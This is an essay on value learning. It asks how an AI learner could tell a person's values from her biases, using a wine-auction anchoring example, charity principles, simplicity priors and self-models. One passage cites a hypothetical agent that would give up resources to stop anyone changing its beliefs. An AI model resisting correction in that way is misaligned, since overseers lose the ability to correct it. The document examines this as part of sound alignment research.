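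The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses this kind of reasoning in probabilities. A listener thinks about why a speaker chose one sentence over another, and the speaker chose it by thinking about how a listener would understand it. This could go on forever, so the model ends with a literal listener, L₀, who knows what the sentences mean and does not think about the speaker at all. In a simple version, with w for a possible state of the world and u for a sentence:

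L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 if it is false

S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)

L₁(w | u) ∝ P(w) · S₁(u | w).

S₁ is a speaker addressing the literal listener, L₁ is a listener reasoning about that speaker, and ∝ means we scale the numbers to add up to 1.

Suppose Ana bid 40, and the learner thinks the right bid was equally likely to be a little below 40, far below, a little above or far above. She can say that her bid was "a bit too high", "far too high", "a bit too low" or "far too low". Taken literally, "a bit too high" is true if 40 was too high by any amount, while "far too high" is true only if it was far too high. The sentences about "low" work the same way.

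Ana says, "A bit too high." The literal listener gives probability 1/2 to the right bid being a little below 40 and 1/2 to it being far below. If it was a little below, this is the only true sentence available to Ana, so she always says it. If it was far below, two sentences are true. The literal listener would give the correct state probability 1/2 after hearing "A bit too high" and 1 after hearing the other. Ana chooses between them in proportion to these probabilities, so she says the first with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3. The next listener therefore weighs the two states 1 to 1/3, and gives probability 3/4 to the right bid being only a little below 40. Further rounds raise this to 5/6 and then 7/8.

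The result depends on the meanings the literal listener starts with. We can reverse them, so that "high" means "low" and vice versa, or leave them blank, so that every sentence is true in every state.

| Starting meanings | Probability of "a little below 40": literal listener, then one, two and three rounds | Probability that 40 was too high, in every round |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 | 1 |
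| mirrored | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| blank | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

With English meanings, each round helps the learner tell a slight overbid from a large one, but no number of rounds changes whether 40 was too high or too low. The learner never learns anything if the meanings start out blank. The base case has to come from outside the model, and English speakers supply it by convention.

Lewis's account of this convention uses the cry "ionlay", pig Latin for "lion". Karl wants to say it only when a lion is present, and he believes that his partners want the same. When he hears it, he believes there is a lion, and he thinks they respond the same way. He also believes that they expect all this of him, and so on upwards. The series never ends, but this is harmless because at the higher levels Lewis requires only that nobody expects the contrary. Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, reports that Davidson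 considered regularity the weak point of Lewis's theory, because the only thing that recurs is the way people interpret the sounds. If so, the base case would have to come from interpretation, which requires charity.

Either way, the base case determines what "too high" means, but not whether Ana is right when she says it. The simple model assumes that she knows the true state. Suppose instead that she gets the direction wrong 20 percent of the time, confusing a little below with a little above and far below with far above. Then when she says "a bit too high", the probability that 40 was too high is 80 percent, however many rounds the learner completes. The learner has to get her error rate from another source.

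### How much does the argument for charity prove?

Davidson's argument is about an interpreter who begins with nothing, unlike a value learner that already understands English. *The limit of charity and agreement* (2008) objects that such radical interpretation is suitable only for particular cases, so charity is limited in scope too. Quine would have disagreed, since he thought, as quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, that the same problem arises between speakers of one language, except that we have to make a deliberate effort not to assume our neighbours mean what we would mean by the same words.

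Even if Quine is right, the argument supports charity only toward what Ana says as a whole. A learner that doubted everything she said could no longer tell what her words mean, but it could doubt just her remarks about anchoring and still understand her, as her friends do when they think she is fooling herself.

Charity is also compatible with more than one interpretation. Davidson accepts that when other people seem to think differently from us, no principle or evidence can settle whether they have different beliefs or different concepts. Elsewhere he compares choosing between such interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which doesn't affect how hot anything is. The comparison fails for Ana, because an assistant would bid 25 on one interpretation and 40 on another.

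If two interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly and still disagreed about what Karl wants, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He offers this as a statement of faith, not an argument. But he grants that sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and we have to compromise, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Ana is in this position. Rationalization favours the greedy reading, which gives her a good reason for each bid, while Charity favours the anchored one, which gives her ordinary desires. On Lewis's view, if the best interpretations remain tied, her attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. We could credit her only with the attitudes they share, but they disagree about whether she should bid 40 or 25.

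Another objection is that charity describes how interpreters behave, not what goes on in the speaker's mind. Lewis anticipates the complaint that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair answer to someone who has to interpret Karl today. It works less well if two interpreters disagree about what the wine is worth, since each can be charitable to Ana and attribute a different mistake to her.

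Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* sets out a deeper answer from Lewis. On Lewis's view, everyday psychology defines belief and desire by the role they play in making people's behaviour mostly reasonable. Something that did not come close to playing that role would not be a desire, so charity does describe minds, and nobody has to stipulate that it does. Lewis makes a similar point in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Hilary Putnam had argued that any rule we lay down for interpreting our language is just more language to interpret. Lewis replies that our words do have fairly definite meanings, so something other than our stipulations must help to fix them. Likewise, a value learner could stop interpreting without first being told that it may.

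Everyday psychology is vague, though. As Elliott explains, Lewis thought of it as a tool for ordinary use that implies little that is definite about unusual cases. Lewis also wanted to keep specialised scientific findings out of the definitions of belief and desire, because definitions that included them would be about something else. On this view, we can use laboratory results about anchoring to learn how people behave, but not to define what Ana wants. Davidson, by contrast, lets the interpreter use scientific knowledge to decide which errors are explicable.

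### When people are irrational in the same way every time

Psychologists have found many systematic errors in people's reasoning. Thagard and Nisbett describe people who thought an unusual proportion of boys was as likely at a hospital with 45 births a day as at one with 15, although proportions vary more in small samples. In another experiment, people thought worse of welfare recipients in general after reading about one squalid case, even when told that the case was highly unusual.

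An interpreter can always make a person look rational by inventing another desire. Critics of experiments on betting did this when they suggested that people who bet badly were maximising their self-esteem or amusement instead of their winnings. The greedy reading of Ana also invents a desire to make her look rational. Thagard and Nisbett accept that such explanations may be true, but they want independent evidence for them. They distinguish five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never calling them irrational. They recommend the middle one, which allows an interpreter to call people irrational only with an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead.

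By this standard, the learner may call Ana's bid a mistake caused by the number if psychologists can explain how anchors shift people's bids. The standard also makes it possible to help her, because nobody could point out an error or teach people to avoid it if interpreters had to count every choice as rational.

Neither Davidson nor Lewis requires perfect rationality. Davidson's method leaves room for disagreement, and he says it is meant to make disagreement meaningful. Elliott quotes Lewis's remark that our rationality is very imperfect and that ordinary people know it. Everyday psychology therefore assumes only that people are near enough to rational. These replies reconcile charity with the experiments, but they also make it less useful to the learner, because the more errors charity allows, the less it helps the learner judge whether any particular remark of Ana's is one of them.

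### Is charity a principled place to stop?

Charity is a more plausible reason than the breakfast rule for stopping in one place and not another. It applies to everything Ana says and does at once, so the learner doesn't have to explain why it trusts her second-level statements and not her third. But charity covers only her speech as a whole, so the learner needs another reason to treat her self-assessments in particular as reliable.

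Charity also doesn't require Ana to vouch for her own reliability. The learner can base its assumption that she is mostly rational on what it takes to understand a speaker, or on what people in general are like.

Charity gives a reason to reject the sign-flipped reading and to consider a consistent inverter unlikely. It is a normative assumption, which the test allows, and unlike the breakfast rule, it has no equally good opposite, because a learner that assumed everyone was mostly wrong could not learn their language. But charity doesn't rule out the more ordinary rival reading, in which 40 was right and Ana sincerely gives the textbook answer.

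Whether charity handles anchoring correctly depends on the version. An interpreter who uses Rationalization alone will choose the greedy reading, on which Ana makes no error by paying more after a high number. Grandy's humanity and Lewis's refined charity imply that she does make an error, because they assume that her basic values resemble ours, and we don't care about the machine. They also correctly imply that she makes no error by paying more for a bottle that turns out to hold twice as much wine, since that would matter to us too. But interpreters who thought random numbers were relevant to the price of wine could apply the same principles and conclude that Ana had made no mistake.

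## Can consistency and simplicity pick out the right reading?

Charity still allows one ordinary rival to the anchored reading, in which 40 was the right bid, the low number pulled Ana down to 25, and her self-criticism only repeats the textbook answer. To exclude this reading, a learner might stop searching for a level it can trust and instead treat her bids, her remarks, her remarks about those remarks and her later conduct as one body of evidence. It would then choose the reading that makes the best sense of all of it. Philosophers call this kind of support coherence. In the sceptics' trilemma it counts as circular reasoning, but a large circle may be better than a small one if its parts could easily have failed to fit together.

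### When words and later efforts agree

Suppose Ana says she should have bid 25. Before the next auction, she asks a friend to bid for her and to stop at 25 whatever the machine shows. Neither act proves much alone, since the remark could be politeness and the limit could mean she is short of money this month. But one assumption, that the wine is worth about 25 to her, explains both, so each makes it more likely that the other means what it seems to mean. Armstrong used the same reasoning about the person who claimed to want the sword and then tried to get it.

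One standard way to quantify a preference for simplicity is to give each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits needed to describe it, so every extra bit halves the weight. Suppose the learner considers only planners that serve a person's values well apart from a list of biases, and each bias takes 10 bits to describe. The anchored reading needs one bias, the pull of the high number. The textbook reading needs three, one each for the pull of the low number, the false remark and the misguided instruction to the friend.

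| Evidence | Anchored reading | Textbook reading | Odds for the anchored reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| bids | 10 bits | 10 bits | even |
| bids and remark | 10 bits | 20 bits | about 1,000 to 1 |
| bids, remark and instruction | 10 bits | 30 bits | about 1,000,000 to 1 |

The last row assumes that Ana makes a separate error each time. If she has one false belief, that the wine is worth only 25 to her, it explains both the remark and the instruction. The textbook reading then takes 20 bits with or without the friend, and the odds stay at about 1,000 to 1 however often she acts on her belief. People who are sincerely wrong about themselves usually act on their false beliefs, so the version of the rival with a single false belief is more realistic.

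The sign-flipped reading needs even less added complexity to fit the evidence, because it reverses every act and statement at once. If its two minus signs add one bit each, the odds against it are 4 to 1, and nothing Ana says or does will change them. Even this small advantage for the sensible reading depends on the programming language. Flipping a reading twice restores the original, so in a language whose basic search looks for the lowest score, the sensible reading might be the one that needs the minus signs.

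The calculation also began by excluding every planner that wasn't nearly rational. Much of its result depended on this normative assumption. Without it, the learner has to consider the indifferent planner, which produces all of Ana's bids, remarks and instructions without conflict. Researchers disagree about whether simplicity alone could exclude such readings.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

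Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate readings are nearly as simple as any reading can be, and conjectured that the sensible one is considerably more complex. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that the conjecture is poorly supported and that the argument as a whole proves too much.

He first puts physics into the same form. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C.

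| | People | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| What the parts must produce | p(R) = π | L(C) = E |
| First degenerate version | the planner returns π whatever the reward | the laws produce E from an empty void |
| Second degenerate version | the reward lists everything the person does | the initial conditions are E, and the laws do nothing |

The degenerate versions of physics are also at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, because they can use that pair to generate E. Relying on them to answer "what if" questions would be disastrous. Suppose we ask whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had been on the internet. Laws that produce E under any conditions would still produce E with the codes published, so publishing them would seem harmless.

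Few philosophers of science would conclude that a preference for simplicity cannot find the laws of physics, so Kokotajlo looks for a fault in the argument and finds it in the conjecture. The sensible reading of Ana could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate her behaviour. Any program that reproduces her behaviour will be long, because that behaviour comes from a messy brain in a varied world. The indifferent planner has to contain such a program, since it returns her policy. If the shortest such program works by running the anchored planner on her real values, the indifferent planner contains the sensible reading plus some extra code, and a search for the simplest pair would find the sensible reading first.

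Kokotajlo then disputes the reasons for the conjecture. Anchoring takes a lot of detail to describe, which shows that the sensible reading is complex, but not that anything else is simpler. The sensible reading contains more information than the policy, but so does any program that generates the policy. For example, describing a number as a row of nines adds information about English spelling that the number lacks, but the description can still be shorter than the number. The long failure to find a simple rule that separates values from errors doesn't show that none exists, since physicists haven't finished their work either.

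He suspects that the best account of a person's brain will have many components, and that people will argue about which of them a machine should serve and which it should improve on, and he doesn't claim that the sensible reading is the simplest generator. But simplicity seems to work in one of his examples. Someone says they want to help the poor, but gives little and ineffectively, and makes sure that others see it. We could explain this by a sincere desire and several biases, or by a desire to look generous. The second explanation is simpler, and many of us would accept it. A learner that also accepted it would be rejecting what the person says about their own values, so coherence doesn't always support people's statements about themselves.

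### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong agreed that the three degenerate readings are easy to rule out, and thought two bits of information would be enough. But similar readings would still meet the new requirement. For example, if a designer banned planners that ignore the reward function, a planner that consulted it only when buying thimbles would still be allowed. Each further ban takes more information, and Armstrong argued that a designer who excluded all the similar readings would have defined the sensible reading by hand.

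Armstrong also defended the conjecture by comparing the readings to compressed files. The sensible reading determines how biased Ana is in every possible situation, while the degenerate ones make her bias zero everywhere or total everywhere. A file that unpacks into a picture plus a second, complicated picture should be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, because the shortest program for Ana's behaviour might already run the sensible planner, and then specifying her biases would add no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but he took the lack of any known simple way to derive biases from behaviour as evidence against it. That is weak evidence, since nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour at all.

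Armstrong's reply about physics is stronger. Physicists want to know what happens in the world and what would happen in experiments they haven't run, which is like learning Ana's whole policy. Unlimited data and computing power would let them finish that job. With the same resources, the value learner would know everything Ana would ever do but would still have to decide what she values.

In the same discussion, Shah made the related point that predicting behaviour doesn't require splitting it into a planner and a reward, so successful prediction is no evidence that a learner has found the right split. He accepted that physicists need to separate laws from starting conditions to answer "what if" questions, and that simplicity alone might fail them there too. But he thought that if their split works, it works because the same laws really do hold for any starting state. He would be astonished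 if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour in the same way.

The theory of invisible angels in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* helps show where the difference lies. A reader of that post imagines an agent that cares about angels and would act differently depending on whether it believed in them, though no observation could support or undermine the belief. The agent would even give up resources to stop anyone from changing its mind. A machine built to serve Ana's values similarly has a goal that refers to something her behaviour can't reveal.

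Armstrong's last answer is that the sign-flipped reading is about as complex as the sensible one, even if Kokotajlo is right about everything else. Kokotajlo replied that any theory has a reversed version whose reversals cancel out, so the objection would make simplicity useless everywhere. But physicists don't need to choose between two such versions if both make the same predictions, whereas the two readings of Ana recommend different bids.

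Kokotajlo's objection does show that the conjecture remains unproven, and that the sensible reading may be simpler than the three degenerate ones. If so, a learner might need little help. Armstrong calculated that if n programs no longer than the sensible one all generate Ana's behaviour, log₂ n bits are enough to pick it out, which is 10 bits for about a thousand programs. Shah was less hopeful. He estimated that if N readings have similar complexity, the right one has about a 1 in N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that a search for the simplest theory would never settle on a modified copy, because the copy is longer than the original. That rules out copies that add something to the sensible reading, but not a different, equally short way of dividing Ana's behaviour.

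Another participant suggested that the learner needn't rely on simplicity alone. Unlike the systems physicists study, people make statements about the split itself, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television", and a good decomposition should be compatible with them. Armstrong replied that such a statement is an act of speech, and asked how the learner knows whether it is true. Every decomposition of Ana's policy already predicts her statements, so to learn more from them the learner has to assume that true statements are more likely than false ones.

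### A speaker who undermines herself

A learner that weighs everything together also has to deal with conflicting statements. Suppose Ana says, "The number swayed me," and then, "I am usually wrong when I say I was swayed."

A learner that believes everything she says concludes that the number did sway her and that this is one of the rare times she is right about it. The two statements are consistent because "usually" allows exceptions. But if she makes the first remark at each of ten auctions and the learner believes her each time, it will think that she was right all ten times and that she is usually wrong. Those beliefs contradict each other unless she has made many false remarks elsewhere.

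Letting the higher level win avoids the contradiction. If "usually" means 80 percent of the time, the learner now thinks there is a 20 percent chance the number swayed her. But she may then say, "I'm always too hard on my own judgement," which overrules the second remark and restores the first. A fourth remark could reverse the result again, so the learner's conclusion depends on when she stops talking. Some remarks also have no definite level. "I am usually wrong about myself" is a remark about herself, so it would have to overrule itself.

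The remaining rule is to weigh all the levels together. For an invented example, suppose good judges of their own biases are right 80 percent of the time about whether a number swayed them, and poor judges 20 percent. The learner thinks that Ana is a good judge with probability 80 percent, and it has no prior opinion on whether the number swayed her. Her first remark raises that probability to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

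The effect of her second remark depends on what sort of person would make it.

| Good judges who would say "I am usually wrong" | Poor judges who would say it | Probability that the number swayed her |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 68 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 47 percent |
| none | 50 percent | 20 percent |

In the first row, good and poor judges are equally likely to make the modest remark, so it is no evidence about which kind Ana is. In the middle row, the remark raises the odds that she is a poor judge from 1:4 to 5:4. In the last row, only poor judges make the remark, and the learner reaches the same figure as when the higher level takes priority.

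This is the best of the three rules, since it can handle any number of remarks and doesn't depend only on the latest one. But the learner needs the percentages in the first two columns before it can use the remark. Those percentages describe how people's reliability affects what they say, so they are assumptions about the planner.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a method for resolving such conflicts called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person treats all their judgements and principles as open to revision, compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together.

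Ana might begin with the principle that random numbers don't affect what wine is worth, and the judgement that 40 was a fair price for this bottle. If she thinks that only the number made 40 seem fair, she can give up the judgement. If she instead decides that the high number was partly relevant because it reminded her how much rare bottles sell for, she can qualify the principle. Both outcomes are coherent, but they lead to different bids. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium only in passing, as one of several proposals that are "underdefined and disputed". Ana's case supports the claim that it is underdefined, because the method doesn't specify which belief she should treat as less secure.

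It also matters who does the adjusting. If Ana does it, the learner finds out what she would say after long reflection. That is probably a better guide than what she says offhand, but it is still part of her policy, so it can't rule out the sign-flipped reading. A learner that treats her final view as correct by definition has made another stipulation. If the learner does the adjusting, it must already have some measure of how secure each of her judgements is.

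### Letting every level be reinterpreted

Abram Demski, in *Learning Normativity* (2020), sets out what it would take for a machine to learn with no final authority at any level. His model is the way people learn a language. Children hear plenty of mistakes but learn to tell them from correct usage. They do this using what people commonly say, corrections and a few explicit rules, none of which is completely reliable. As Demski puts it, "Any one piece of feedback is suspect", and even dictionaries contain spelling errors.

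Value learning already applies this idea once, since a designer who can't write down what people value builds a system to learn it. If the designer can't write down how to learn values either, another system could learn that, and so on. Demski thinks each step makes some progress but leaves a new specification problem one level up. He therefore wants a single learner that accepts feedback about every level, including how it handles feedback. People can comment on only a limited number of levels, so what the learner picks up at one level must carry over to others.

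Such a system would have to be able to reinterpret feedback. The learner might first take Ana's remarks literally, and later learn from people's corrections that speakers choose their words with a listener in mind. It would then reinterpret everything she had said, as well as the corrections.

People could also object to how the learner thinks, without pointing to a wrong result. They might tell it to discard the hypothesis that Ana always acts against her own interests. An ordinary probabilistic learner can do this, but it learns no general lesson. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 20 percent and a near copy another 20 percent. When it deletes the first, it rescales the rest, and the near copy rises to 25 percent. This is Armstrong's problem with the relatives of degenerate readings, and Demski wants a learner that would recognise that the two hypotheses are related.

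Demski's prototype uses a quantilizer, which takes a set of options that someone considers safe, ranks them with a value function, and picks at random from the top few percent, so that it never relies completely on the ranking. He has other quantilizers choose the value function, the safe set and the percentage, and still others choose theirs. A tree of quantilizers with n levels starts from 3ⁿ elements, or 243 for five levels. If adding another level no longer changes the results, there is no point in going higher.

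Demski found that the prototype could settle in many different places, some of them crazy, depending on its starting elements. It also used a fixed rule to convert people's feedback into changes, so it couldn't reinterpret feedback as he wanted. Harmful starting elements might even select successors that looked harmless, then disappear from the settled result while the damage remained.

For example, suppose a much cruder learner starts with odds of 3 to 2 that Ana is reliable. It uses that opinion to interpret her claim to be reliable, then counts the result as fresh evidence, which squares the odds. Repeating this takes the odds from 9 to 4 to 81 to 16, and then to about 26 to 1. A learner that started at 2 to 3 would reach about 26 to 1 against her on the same evidence. Each learner's beliefs end up supporting one another. A careful statistician wouldn't let a learner count its own opinion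 as evidence, but a learner that reinterprets its feedback in light of earlier feedback has to avoid a similar mistake.

Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, reached the same conclusion about the general approach. A level that judges itself would stop the regress, but the outcome would depend heavily on the learner's initial beliefs, and different self-examining learners could disagree. The review also questions the comparison with language, which has no single standard of correctness. For example, journalists and novelists follow different norms about facts. If norms about spending differ as much, a learner could master them all without learning which one applies to Ana.

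A follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, accepts that designers can't avoid all assumptions but argues that they usually assume more than they mean to. They want to give a system a rough direction toward good outcomes, but end up telling it exactly what counts as good. In the comments, Demski explains why nobody yet knows how to build a system that avoids this. Each hypothesis would include claims about how to evaluate hypotheses, so the learner's confidence in a hypothesis could depend on itself. A new observation would then change the learner's confidence in some hypotheses directly and in others because of what the first group implied about them, and it isn't clear that this could obey the ordinary rules of probability.

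The sign-flipped reading raises a difficulty for the plan even if someone solves these problems. *complete feedback*, a later post by Demski, argues that feedback limited to certain kinds of output always leaves some unwanted hypotheses that it can't rule out, so trainers need to be able to give feedback on the hypotheses themselves. A trainer could then order the learner to discard the sign-flipped reading, but this works only if the learner takes the order at face value. If all feedback is open to reinterpretation, the learner could also consider the possibility that the trainer gives orders contrary to the trainer's own interests, and so keep the reading. Excluding it requires at least one instruction that the learner can't reinterpret in this way.

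Shah doubts that a learner needs to handle every level. He worries that in abstract discussions people overlook considerations that would be obvious to them in a concrete case, so their feedback may get worse at higher levels. He would settle for a way of interpreting people that is good enough to make the system helpful and open to correction. This is a sensible aim for engineers, and it would make most of the higher levels unnecessary. The designers would still need some reason to think their first interpretation was good enough, and the learner's later consistency with itself would not give them one.

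### What coherence leaves to be assumed

A learner that relies on coherence still has a starting assumption, but it is spread over the weights the learner gives to different biases, kinds of speaker and ways of reading feedback. This is better than trusting one statement completely, because a single false remark no longer ruins everything and later evidence can correct many errors. It also makes the assumption harder to find and criticise. Anyone can see what is wrong with the breakfast rule, but few people could tell which of a thousand prior weights would lead an assistant to overbid for Ana.

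Coherence answers the objection about arbitrary levels better than stipulating a stopping point does, because the learner doesn't stop at any particular level. The learner also doesn't need Ana to vouch for herself, provided that the weights come from somewhere else.

Coherence doesn't exclude the sign-flipped reading, which fits everything Ana does and says as well as the anchored reading does. A learner can rule it out by assuming from the start that planners are nearly rational, but then the exclusion comes from that assumption rather than from coherence. Coherence gives more reason to reject the textbook reading if that reading requires Ana to make a new error every time, but adds little if one false belief about herself explains all the errors.

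Whether the learner can classify anchoring as a bias depends on how much Ana says. A single bias would explain why her bids follow the machine, but so would a single taste for matching random numbers. If both explanations take the same number of bits, her bids alone don't favor either one. Her regret and her instruction to the friend favor the bias, because someone who enjoyed matching numbers would have no reason to cap her own bids. A bidder who never notices the effect wouldn't regret it or guard against it. In that case, the learner can't classify even this familiar bias as a mistake without assuming that random numbers don't matter.

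## Would seeing how the speaker's mind works settle what counts as a mistake?

A bidder who never notices that random numbers affect her bids can't report it, so a learner has only the bids themselves. These are consistent with both a bias and a preference for bids that match the numbers. The learner might do better if it could see how she arrives at her bids, because Theorem 1 is about policies, and two people with the same policy may produce it in different ways.

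An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example from poker. Alice can call Bob's bet, which means matching it and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money already staked. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens. That pair is improbable, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob, expect to lose, and hope to flatter him. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and neither explanation requires assuming a perverse planner.

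Her call fits both explanations, but the programs that could have produced it look quite different:

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| What she uses to estimate her chance of winning | her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Her estimate in this hand | above one half | below one half |
| Her rule | call if the estimate is above one half | call if the estimate is below one half |

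Asking her might not help. According to *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, an earlier post about the case, people have strong motives to mislead others about both attraction and poker strategy.

The two Alices would act differently in other poker hands. If Bob looked worried, the Alice who wants his love would fold, while the one who wants money would still call. But *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice* points out that we rely on normative assumptions when we infer her motives from her wider behavior. Without those assumptions, an Alice who wants love could act exactly like one who wants money in every situation.

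*Anchoring vs taste a model* describes two agents that always behave identically. Each will pay £3 for a chocolate bar after a film in which a wheel lands on £100, and £1 if the wheel lands on £0.01. Each will also pay £3 if the film shows that the bar contains nuts, and £1 if it doesn't. In each agent, one part picks out the relevant facts and passes them to another part, which has also seen the film and names a price. The facts passed on include the nuts but not the wheel in the first agent, and the reverse in the second.

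Armstrong adds the normative assumption that facts the agent doesn't pass on are irrelevant to its reward. Under this assumption, the first agent has an anchoring bias and likes nuts, while the second likes high numbers and has an irrational weakness for nuts. He accepts both verdicts, though he wouldn't call the second agent human. In *Three anchorings* he acknowledges that this approach abandons algorithmic equivalence, the principle that two programs count as the same if they always give the same output for the same input.

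### Where the number enters

Armstrong applied the idea to anchoring in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a pair of posts from 2018. His toy bidder gives a quarter of the weight to the random number n. If V is the bidder's own valuation of the object, we can write this as

bid = ¾ · V + ¼ · n.

V is the average of three numbers, which represent how much the bidder needs the object, how they feel on seeing it, and how it compares with similar objects. Suppose Ana's numbers are 24, 36 and 30, so V is 30. She bids 22.5 + 17.5 = 40 if the machine shows 70, and 22.5 + 2.5 = 25 if it shows 10.

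The number could also enter earlier. If Ana scaled all three components down by a quarter and added ¾ · n to one of them, their average would again be ¾ · V + ¼ · n. Armstrong thinks it matters which component the number is added to. A random number has no bearing on how much she needs wine or what similar bottles are like, so if it enters through either of those, its effect is an error. If it enters through her feelings, this is weak evidence that she enjoys bidding near it. A sudden scream would also affect her feelings, and we wouldn't call that a miscalculation.

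These verdicts depend on how we label the components. If we swapped the labels "feelings" and "similar objects", the same wiring would lead to the opposite conclusion. Armstrong wants to base the labels on what each component does in other circumstances, such as whether it always draws on memories of similar objects. He admits that the underdetermination result still applies, with algorithms in place of planners, and that he has no principled reason for his rule, only that it gives the right answer in this case.

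A commenter doubted that looking inside adds anything, because such differences in wiring would always show up somewhere in behaviour. If so, a brain scan would only be a quicker way to learn Ana's policy and couldn't help choose between decompositions of it. Armstrong replied that brain structure might add nothing to behaviour for a machine that could examine every possible situation, but that it would give real machines more information. The two chocolate buyers are a better answer, since they show that inner differences need not affect behaviour at all.

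### What Ana expects to bid

The second of the 2018 posts gives the bidder a model of itself, which it uses to plan ahead. For example, Ana may need to decide how much cash to take to the auction. Her self-model leaves out the machine:

expected bid = V.

A learner that could see both formulas would reason as follows:

1. The number has a quarter of the weight in her bids. This is a fact about how she works.
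2. The number is missing from her self-model, so she mispredicts her bids. She expects 30, and goes over by 10 after the high number and under by 5 after the low one. This is also a fact.
3. Her self-model is the correct account of what she values. This is a normative assumption.
4. The number is no part of her values, so its influence is a bias.
5. The wine is worth 30 to her, so both bids were mistakes.

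Armstrong defines an agent's reward as the reward it models itself as having. This definition covers the last three steps, and it gives an answer even if Ana never notices the effect or regrets it. It can also distinguish between interpretations that fit her bids and remarks equally well, because she could make the same two bids with different expectations.

| What Ana expects to bid | Effect of the high number | Effect of the low number | Mistaken bid |
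|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | adds 15 | none | 40 |
| 30 | adds 10 | takes away 5 | both |
| 40 | none | takes away 15 | 25 |

In the last row, the textbook reading, Ana's bid of 40 was right and she criticises it only because she has read about anchoring. If her inner expectation is 40 while she says she should have bid 25, the learner has a reason to distrust the remark.

In a second version of the example, the bidder is sometimes aware of the number's effect. Whenever it is aware, and only then, it stops its future self from seeing the number. Armstrong finds it "very justifiable" to conclude that the bidder opposes the anchoring. But if Ana covers up the machine, that is another action in her policy, and the sign-flipped reading predicts it as well as any other. Seeing how her mind works only explains why she covers it on some days and not on others. An observer who didn't know when she was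 aware might think she liked the number on the days she left it uncovered.

### What a self-model leaves out

Ana's self-model could also leave out something she values. Suppose she always expects to bid 30, but bids 35 when an old rival is in the room because she enjoys the contest. If she never remembers this enjoyment when planning, the learner will classify the enjoyment as a bias, just like the machine's effect.

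Ana's model of herself has to be simpler than she is, because it must fit inside her own head. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar limit on an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is too small to store an accurate, detailed model of that world. A detail may therefore be missing from Ana's model because there was no room for it, not because she doesn't care about it.

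Accurate self-knowledge causes the opposite problem. If Ana reads about anchoring and learns to predict her bids exactly, her expected bid becomes ¾ · V + ¼ · n. A learner that equated her self-model with her values would now conclude that she values matching the number, when she has only discovered a weakness. Armstrong avoids this by assuming that the self-model also separates values from biases. The learner then has to find out which of her own behaviour Ana approves of, as well as how she expects to behave, and her approval is harder to recognise than her predictions.

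She may also change her mind. One reader of the self-modelling post imagines a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing position on whether it satisfies their full preferences, although the experience stays the same. The reader suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about whether some drives are values or biases. Armstrong agreed that there was none in principle, but thought we could make good judgements in practice. If he is right, a learner that relies on a self-model must also choose which moment's self-model to use. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes people as having fragments of models, such as the passing thought "he's being silly", which often contradict one another and so make that choice harder.

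### How to tell an estimate from a wish

The programs for Alice were easy to read because Armstrong and Mindermann had given the variables helpful names, such as one for her probability of winning. They warn that the argument works only if those names are accurate. The states of a brain have no such labels, and working out what they refer to is called the symbol-grounding problem.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* shows that the same code can fit opposite motives, depending on what a variable in it is called. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and folds whenever a certain number, based only on his manner, is low. If the number estimates her chance of winning, she folds to save money. If it estimates the strength of Bob's hand, a low number means she thinks he is bluffing, and she folds a hand she expects to win in order to lose to him.

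Armstrong suggests looking at how the number changes. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or if it also rises when Alice has better cards, it is more plausibly an estimate of her chance of winning. He thinks only a few interpretations of a program's symbols will make sense when the program is detailed enough and well enough connected to the world.

In his other example, one part of the mind is consistently wrong. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice choose "dolphin", but her program calculates that "New York" is closer. Worse, its model of Bob's associations gets less accurate after every round. She might be trying to lose, but Armstrong would say she is trying and failing to understand Bob if this component belongs to a larger one she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him. This is charity again, applied to parts of a mind instead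 of sentences. We interpret the faulty part as mistaken because most of what surrounds it makes sense as a model of Bob.

A learner that looks only at the structure of the speaker's mind can't rule out the sign-flipped reading. Suppose Ana's brain gives each possible bid a number and picks the bid with the highest number. We can call the number "how good this would be for me" and say she picks the best bid, or call it "how bad this would be for me" and say she picks the worst. To prefer the first label, the learner has to use facts about what the number is connected to, for example that it rises when Ana is warm, fed or among friends. Those facts support the first label only if such things are usually good for her, which is a normative assumption, though a very safe one.

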